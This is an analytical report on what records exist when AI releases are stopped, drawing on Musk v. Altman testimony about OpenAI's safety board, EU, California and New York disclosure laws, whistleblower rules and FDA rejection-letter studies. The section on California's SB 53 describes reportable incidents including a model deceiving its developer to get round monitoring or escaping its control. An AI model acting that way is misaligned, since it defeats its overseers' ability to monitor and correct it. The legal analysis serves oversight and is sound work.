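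Discovery can recover records that their writers expected to disappear. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of lying to colleagues. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent it to three directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Two years later, Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about the memo, which had become Exhibit 19.

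Lawyers also need to know what to ask for. Sutskever had written a similar memo about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his own lawyers had a copy, but Molo had not received one. "You never asked for it," Sutskever's lawyer told him, adding that another exhibit and press reports had mentioned the memo. Molo disputed this. Nobody outside a company would know to ask for the risk memo for a cancelled feature, because they wouldn't know that the feature or the memo existed.

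Companies resist discovery hardest when a competitor is suing. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI feared Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, was using his lawsuit to learn about its technology, and that it asked the court to police his demands closely. Plans for unreleased products are among the records a company would most want to keep from a rival.

### OpenAI's safety board in court

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Safety reviews came up anyway, because Musk's lawyers argued that skipping them breached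 the mission.

Exhibits in Musk v. Altman show that OpenAI's founders discussed a check on releases before the organisation existed. In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they start a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises both emails. They are evidence of what Altman intended, but can't show whether anyone later used such a power.

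Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This internal group, separate from the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. Campbell said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

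The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, was about what Altman had told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified in a recorded deposition that he had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. The lawyer next asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*), and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

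Murati had first-hand knowledge of what Altman said to her. Whether it was false depends on what the lawyers had told him, and OpenAI could try to withhold that advice as privileged. Sutskever knew even less. His memo had a section on the episode, but its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not discussed the matter with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

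His answer leaves open whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Altman's statement may have led OpenAI to bypass the board, or Murati or someone else may have sent the model for review anyway. Molo argued that OpenAI released it unreviewed. His expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, testified that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But according to Piedmont Exedra's report of that day's hearing, Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, so his testimony is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

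Tasha McCauley, who was a director when the board fired Altman in November 2023, also testified that he had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider's account, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, describes a false claim that the model needed no review before its launch in India. The account seems to merge two episodes, since Campbell's testimony about India concerned GPT-4 in Bing. A researcher counting incidents from press summaries could easily list one bypassed review twice or combine two into one.

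Helen Toner, another former director, said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" at not being told. Directors can't stop a launch by objecting to its potential harms if they only hear about it afterwards.

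### What the witnesses conceded

Murati's testimony about Altman is weak evidence of an internal objection on grounds of harm. In a 2022 document she had complained to him of "constant panic" and changing priorities. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) reports that she stood by those criticisms in her deposition but said her concerns were "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She had also wanted him to stay as chief executive. In these accounts she does not describe GPT-4 Turbo as dangerous.

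Campbell also conceded, under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Musk agreed that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk.

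Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and spoke of "misunderstandings". OpenAI also called Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board, who said about 200 people worked on safety at the company and he had not seen OpenAI put profit first. KTVU's *Live updates* reports both men's testimony. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could not say from experience how OpenAI had handled GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

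On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether the testimony about the safety board proved a breach. Musk said he would appeal. The testimony is still stronger evidence than an anonymous account, because it was given under oath and the other side could challenge it.

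### What stayed out of the record

OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The investigation could have settled some of these questions, but the company published only a summary. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the summary stated that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That is consistent with Murati's account of her own motives, but outsiders cannot check the summary against the interviews behind it. Zilis testified that she was troubled by how little the public had learned from the investigation.

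Musk asked the judge to exclude WilmerHale's findings, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. She largely agreed. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The judge did not want a "mini-trial on the investigation itself".

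The same order excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left. They were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, and Musk had no other relevant use for them. The judge also excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's firing. These rulings protect the right to cross-examine and do not mean the statements were false. A historian can still use the posts and the article, with the usual caution, so a trial record should never be the only source for a case.

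Sealing hides other material that the parties have already exchanged. Sutskever's lawyer designated his deposition highly confidential from the outset, and the published transcript jumps from page 169 to page 300. In one dispute, Gonzalez Rogers refused most of the requests to seal, letting Musk redact a single sentence, but she postponed a decision on "competitively sensitive information" in an expert's testimony. Information about a cancelled product that a company might revive could fall into that category.

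Thousands of pages became public before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial began. If the whole case had settled then, those pages would have stayed public, but Campbell would not have been cross-examined in front of a jury. An earlier settlement would have kept far more from the public, because parties usually exchange documents under a court order that restricts their use, and most of those documents never reach a public file.

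### Why no stopped launch came up

The reported testimony of Campbell, McCauley, Toner and Murati does not describe any launch that the Deployment Safety Board stopped. The closest case appears in press accounts of the events before Altman's firing. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The committee may have held back the other two because of possible harm, or it may not have finished reviewing them. Finding out would require the committee's minutes. People remember the episode for what Altman allegedly said about the approvals and pay little attention to what happened to the two enhancements.

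Altman came close to discussing a stopped deployment once, when Microsoft's lawyer asked what rights Microsoft would have if OpenAI decided not to commercialise its most advanced AI. Altman replied that if OpenAI found a safety reason to hold some research back, Microsoft would not get that research either. He was describing how the contract worked, not a decision OpenAI had made.

Musk's lawyers needed to show that OpenAI had neglected its mission. They had no reason to look for a launch that the safety board had blocked, because it would have suggested the opposite. They would have asked about the India deployment even if the board had blocked ten other releases that year.

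OpenAI had a reason to mention any product its reviewers had stopped at a financial loss, since that would have been a good answer to the charge of putting profit first. The reported testimony includes no such example, which is weak evidence that OpenAI had no dramatic one to offer. The evidence is weak because the company had a simpler defence in the filing deadline, and the judge had discouraged a debate about safety. She had also warned that if one side opened up a subject, the other could ask her to reconsider what she had excluded. A lawyer who told the jury about one successful review could therefore expect requests for the records of all the others.

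Most cancelled releases never lead to a lawsuit, because nobody has grounds to sue. A federal court generally requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury, and nobody was injured in the hypothetical case of the voice feature that a company dropped after its psychologist objected. A business partner might sue over a product it had been promised. An employee might sue for retaliation if the company dismissed her after she opposed the launch, and her lawyers would want every record of the review. The psychologist has no retaliation claim, because her employer took her advice.

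A lawsuit about something else can still reveal a cancelled release. Musk's case was about a charity, but it produced sworn testimony on how OpenAI reviewed its models. A researcher searching court files for cancelled releases should therefore include employment, contract and copyright cases, and look for exhibits the lawyers had little interest in.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government agency can demand documents without having been injured. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

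Whether these demands cover cancelled releases depends on their wording. A request for "safety incidents" would probably miss the voice feature if it covered only harm to users, but might include it if it also covered problems found in testing. A request about safeguards is more likely to turn up cancelled releases, since the minutes of a meeting that blocked a product record a safeguard working.

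The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power would be more relevant to a product that no consumer ever used if the company had told customers that it reviewed every model before release. To test that claim, investigators would need a full list of reviews and their outcomes, including those for products that never launched. The list would be better evidence than anything in Musk's case because it would show how many launches the reviewers had approved, changed or stopped.

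The public might never see documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena, because federal law generally keeps them confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Some would probably become public if the agency brought a case, but its lawyers, like Musk's, would choose the ones that showed a company breaking its promises.

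## What disclosure laws require when a system is never released

A disclosure law can require a company to keep a record or file a report even without a lawsuit or subpoena. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have each passed one for AI. Most of the duties begin when a company releases a system or someone gets hurt, so they usually don't apply when staff stop a release in time.

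Three invented cases help find the exceptions. In the first, a company builds a companion mode for its popular chatbot, but a review panel stops it a week before launch because lonely users could come to depend on it. In the second, a developer trains a model more powerful than any it has sold, then keeps it for its own engineers after safety staff warn that it could carry out cyberattacks by itself. In the third, two employers try out a company's tool for ranking job applicants, and the company drops it when an analyst finds that it marks down older people.

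### The EU AI Act

The Act's main reporting rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to tell national authorities about any serious incident, normally within 15 days. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Even these reports may never become public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that they go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

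The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. The companion mode falls entirely within that exclusion, so its maker doesn't have to give the EU any record of it.

The hiring tool is different because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people outside a regulatory sandbox must submit a plan to the national authority. If it ends the test, it must notify the authority and report the outcome. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring companies to report an averted deployment. The authority would learn that the pilot had stopped, though the company might describe the result as poor accuracy and leave out the analyst's objection. The public cannot see the test's registration unless the company agrees to publish it.

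If the two employers used the tool's rankings to choose whom to interview, the maker may already have put the tool into service, which the Act defines as supplying a system "for first use" for its intended purpose. All the high-risk duties would then apply, including the technical documentation described in the European Commission's *Article 11*. A provider must complete this documentation before release and write it so that authorities can check whether the system complies.

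A company that cancels a high-risk product just before launch would probably have most of the documentation ready, but could delete it. Article 18 requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, and that period never starts for a cancelled product. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, beginning with the system's purpose, provider and version, and a company could supply everything on the list without recording who had argued against the release.

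Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review reports that the rules for high-risk systems used in employment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also delays the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably covers few systems until those rules take effect.

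### A powerful model that stays inside

The EU has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. According to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their computing long in advance.

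That timing could leave a trace of a cancelled model. If the developer in the invented case had planned a European launch, it would have notified the Commission during training, months before its safety staff objected, and the notification would still be on file after the company cancelled the release. A researcher who saw it would have good evidence that release was a realistic prospect, but would not learn from it why the release never happened. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, so even the public might notice a listed model that was never released.

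The rules are less clear if the company never planned a European launch. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research or prototyping. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into a system for its own use. The exemption for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. The definition of own use covers only use "in the Union", so a company whose engineers used the model in Paris might have to notify the Commission, while one that used it only in San Francisco could argue that it did not have to.

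Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. Many follow the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that signatories can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on each model, including their "reasons for proceeding", by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that decides against a release has no equivalent report to send.

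### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of the requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

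AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Neither the companion mode nor the hiring tool comes close to meeting this definition, so neither state's law covers them.

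A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. If an assessment found that an internal model could carry out cyberattacks, the office would learn this from the summary, but the developer would not have to disclose that it had once planned to sell the model.

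Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Outsiders can therefore see the procedure but not individual decisions. Developers must publish a transparency report on a model only when they deploy it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law sets no such period for records on a model the developer decided to withhold.

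California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, a rule that could incidentally cover some averted deployments. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual injury or other harm, but the other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If staff discovered this in ordinary use and the company cancelled the release as a result, it would have to report the deception to the state.

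However, the rule excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, which is where safety testers would expect to find it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its researchers had raised their concerns during testing, so the company may have had nothing it was required to report.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered more near misses. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers narrowed some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public.

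The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report them. Its regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it might not apply to a model developed and used only in California.

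The New York office can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to require developers to keep or submit a list of releases they refused, without a new law. Developers would probably object that the legislature meant information about incidents, which is the Act's first example.

This table shows which records the laws would require in the three cases. The companies might keep others by choice.

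| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion mode stopped by a review panel | None | None | None |
| Powerful model kept for internal use | Possibly a notification, for the Commission; the model's name might appear on a public list | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, for the Office of Emergency Services | The same summary, for the Department of Financial Services, if the company develops or uses the model in New York |
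| Hiring tool dropped during a pilot | Probably a test plan and notice that the test had ended, for the national authority, once the high-risk rules apply | None | None |

The public would learn at most the name of one model. California will publish annual incident reports from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the reports will include only anonymised and combined information.

### What former staff have promised

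If no official holds a record, a researcher has to ask the people who were there, and many of them have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Confidentiality agreements prohibit revealing the company's private information, and non-disparagement agreements prohibit criticising the company, even with facts that are already public.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their equity and released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

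OpenAI did not release them from confidentiality. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because those laws focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

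Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to disclosing averted deployments than non-disparagement is. A former employee who describes how a colleague's warning stopped a dangerous product is praising the company, so a non-disparagement clause would hardly matter. But she would also reveal an unreleased product, its test results and a private discussion.

### Whistleblower protection now

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, or to use contracts to prevent such disclosures. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists or researchers. These rights cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the legislature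 removed them. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

Large developers must also provide a way for these employees to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the person who raised the concern on its investigation and any action taken. Directors and officers must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, unless the report accuses one of them. If a safety engineer used this channel to object to a release and the company cancelled the release, the company would have a record of both the warning and its response. None of the three laws' other provisions would produce as much of a record, but SB 53 doesn't specify how long these reports must be kept and gives the public no right to see them.

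The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects current and former employees who tell a manager or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects contractors and former workers.

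### Disclosing a danger that has passed

None of these laws clearly protects someone who reveals a danger that her employer averted. SB 53 covers activities that "pose" a specific and substantial danger, in the present tense, and New York's labour law is similar. The EU directive covers breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, as well as attempts to conceal them. A company that cancelled a product because its staff objected has probably not broken any rule.

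While the company was still planning to release the cyberattack model, a safety engineer who reasonably believed that it posed a catastrophic danger could have reported it to the attorney general. She may still have that right after the cancellation, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" and "use" of a model, and the company still does both. If it deletes the model, her protection on that ground probably ends.

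She might then have to rely on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If the company announced that it had found no serious danger when its own staff had found one, she could report the announcement as a breach. A vague statement that the company was "focusing on other priorities" would be much harder to challenge. The psychologist who stopped the invented voice feature is in an even weaker position, because a misleading health feature is not a catastrophic risk and her employer did nothing unlawful.

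An employee who talks about an averted danger without the company's permission could be in breach of contract, and her employer could dismiss her or sue, though lack of legal protection doesn't make talking a crime. Federal law gives immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers, but only to report a suspected violation of law. She can speak safely if she keeps to what is already public or if the company gives permission, which it could do if it wanted others to learn from its decision.

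### The White House commitments

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Microsoft and IBM, whose review boards made two of the better-documented refusals, are not among the six.

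Nobody outside the process can yet tell whether the standards will preserve records of refused releases. Much will depend on whether auditors start with launched products or with all proposed releases. Suppose reviewers at one company examine 40 proposed releases in a year, approve 36 and stop four. An auditor who starts with launched products will find 36 reviews and correctly conclude that every product had one, but will miss the four refusals, which would be the best evidence that the reviews had any effect.

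To cover systems that are never released, the standards would have to make companies log each proposal when the review begins, before anyone knows the outcome. The log would need to record objections and the reason for the decision, and companies would have to keep it for a fixed period. Even then, auditors might report only to the company or the government.

### The case against wider duties

Governments have been moving towards lighter duties, partly because of cost. The EU justified its 2026 delay by saying that late technical standards and slow preparations by member states had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,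 2026).

It would be hard for any law on refused releases to specify which ones companies must report. A company cannot report every idea that somebody criticised, and if the duty depended on why a release was refused, lawyers would argue about motives. Lawmakers could choose a simpler trigger, such as a formal vote by a review panel, but product teams would then have a reason to withdraw doubtful proposals before the vote.

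Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publication than to record-keeping. California's legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records law because their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Removing developers' names might not help much, because the state laws apply to only a handful of them. If an annual report mentioned a model withheld because it could help design a pathogen, rivals and journalists would soon guess who made it.

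The most serious objection is again that staff might be less candid and write less down. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company with no written assessment has nothing to summarise. The law limits this loophole by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, which must cover how they assess internal use. But these frameworks have to cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not help with a companion mode.

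A duty to keep records without publishing them would do less damage, but it would still put companies at risk. If the chatbot company rejected the companion mode and later released something similar, an injured user's lawyers could obtain the old records and use them to show that the company had known of the danger. Executives might reasonably prefer not to have such records. Lawmakers could limit their use in court, but then the user would lose evidence that might have won her case.

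Even researchers who want companies to keep more evidence usually focus first on incidents that caused harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an AI agent used, so that investigators can find out why an incident happened. The same files could help explain why a company cancelled an agent before release, if someone had the right to ask for them. Drug companies already face more disclosure, because the US Food and Drug Administration now publishes letters explaining why it rejected their products.

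## A comparison with rejected drugs, where the true reasons can be checked

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides that it cannot approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Until 2025 the FDA kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so a company could choose what to tell the public about a refusal with little risk of being contradicted. FDA staff had access to the letters, and in two studies they compared them with the companies' press releases to measure how much the companies had left out.

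### Sixty-one letters and their press releases

Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 61 letters that the FDA sent between August 2008 and June 2013 (*Comparison of content of FDA letters*, BMJ, 2015). Of these, 48 concerned conventional drugs and 13 concerned biological products (Karst and Torrente, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, 2015). The researchers searched company websites and used search engines to find matching press releases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). They then split each letter into separate statements and checked which ones the company had disclosed (RAPS, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*).

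For 11 of the 61 letters (18%), the company issued no press release. For another 13, it issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release for 24 letters (39%). The study reports the group of 13 as 21% of press releases, but it is 21% of all letters and 26% of the 50 that had a press release. The raw counts, which The Rheumatologist also reported, are safer to quote than the study's percentage.

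Companies disclosed 93 of the 687 reasons (14%) that the FDA gave in 61 rejection letters. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) reports that the median press release contained one statement matching the FDA's reasons.

The 14% figure may make companies look worse than they were, because it counts every reason equally. The average letter contained about 11 reasons. A company that announced the one problem that blocked approval and left out ten requests for minor corrections would have disclosed only 9% of the reasons in its letter without misleading anyone.

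The omissions of serious problems are more telling. In 32 letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial to test safety or effectiveness, which can take years. Companies mentioned this request more often than other problems, but 13 of the 32 left it out. In seven letters, the FDA reported a higher death rate among people who had taken the drug, and only one of those companies mentioned it in a press release. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but these omissions can't be explained as leaving out minor details.

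Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive that the companies' statements were typically accurate but incomplete. A fact-checker would therefore have found few false statements, and would have needed the letter to see what was missing.

The study's figures of 32 requests for trials and seven reports of higher mortality come from 61 older letters, but Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) presents them as findings about more than 200 letters that the FDA published in 2025.

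### Refusals before the review began

If an application is too incomplete to assess, the FDA can also turn it away within 60 days, before a full review, by sending a refuse-to-file letter. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 of these letters for applications submitted from 2008 to 2017. Two investigators independently coded each letter and each company statement, and agreed 91% of the time. They counted a reason as disclosed even if the company mentioned it only partly or in general terms, so they may have overestimated disclosure.

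| | Complete response letters | Refuse-to-file letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters studied | 61 | 103 |
| Company made an announcement | 50 (82%) | 16 (16%) |
| Company disclosed at least one matching reason | 37 (61%) | 11 (11%) |
| Reasons disclosed | 93 of 687 (14%) | 35 of 644 (5%) |

Companies rarely disclosed that they had received a refuse-to-file letter, and most that did were listed on the stock market. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. Private companies disclosed one of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to BioPharma Dive, listed companies have to tell investors about a rejection but typically share only limited information about it. Because of these rules, the public may learn that an application was refused but not why.

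Small companies disclosed 22% of their letters and large ones 10%. The gap could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that one rejected drug matters more to investors in a small company. By the same reasoning, a large technology company could cancel a single chatbot feature without its investors needing to know.

The FDA itself later published 29 of the 103 letters, typically almost three years after sending them, because it had since approved the drugs. By July 2019, 66 letters were still secret. Most were about applications the FDA had not approved, so anyone studying the public letters would have learned mainly about problems companies managed to fix.

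FDA staff conducted both studies, and two people worked on both. The FDA had proposed in 2010 to publish its letters, so its researchers were not neutral about whether companies disclosed enough. While the letters were secret, outsiders could not check how the researchers had coded them.

### The FDA starts publishing, then stops

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) explains that FDA regulations had long prevented the agency from revealing even that an unapproved application existed. The 2010 proposal to publish complete response letters was not adopted. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, but Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner who also decided against publication, said the real obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them. Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner quotes Gottlieb's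 explanation in his Life Science Leader column, *An Incomplete Response*.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past rejection letters. Many were already in a public database, and all concerned drugs the agency later approved, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025). This first batch therefore had the same survivorship bias as the older public letters.

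The bigger change came on 4 September 2025, when the FDA promised to release new letters promptly and published 89 that had never been public. The agency removes trade secrets and other confidential information but leaves in the company's name. According to Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, the 89 letters were the first that the public could read for applications that were pending or had never succeeded. Jungman (2025) points out in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that in roughly two dozen cases, nobody outside had known about the application. Previously, a company could be refused, fix the problems and reapply without the public ever hearing about it.

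In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling challenged the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company by filing a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA change its practice. The firm argued that publication was unlawful and asked the FDA to give companies notice and ten days to contest redactions, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition* (2026). It also cited letters in which the FDA had failed to redact confidential material. Another company, Capricor, had complained that the FDA published its letter without warning and misinterpreted its data.

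The FDA stopped posting new letters that month without announcing it. The health department first confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA published another batch. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters in it, while BioCentury reported 16 in *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing 'commitment to transparency'* (2026). The department then told Fierce Biotech that publication would continue.

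The FDA may not have continued disclosing its complete response letters for long. On 2 October it renewed its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), citing the 2015 finding that companies had not mentioned 85% of the agency's safety and effectiveness concerns. Six weeks later, the disclosures appeared to have paused again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

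The legal basis for publishing the letters is still uncertain. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the government's regulatory agenda, published in 2026, includes a planned FDA rule that would give the commissioner more power to release letters and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed publication, asked Congress for explicit permission in April but left office in May. At a conference in June, the lawyer Eva Temkin argued that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and federal administrative law, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Morrison still considered the question unsettled in late October.

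### Whether companies have become more open

Nobody seems to have measured whether publication changed what companies disclose. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thinks companies now give more detail about rejections, but she told BioSpace (*FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*) that she had not yet seen a formal quantitative analysis. She recalled that when letters were still private, one company kept insisting it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. She later obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, and found that the FDA's position had been clear all along.

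Disc Medicine is the best example of greater openness. It published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026, whereas no company in the refuse-to-file study had released a full letter. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns that investors who sue can compare companies' statements with the FDA's, which gives companies a new reason to be careful. But one company's choice and a plausible incentive don't establish a general change.

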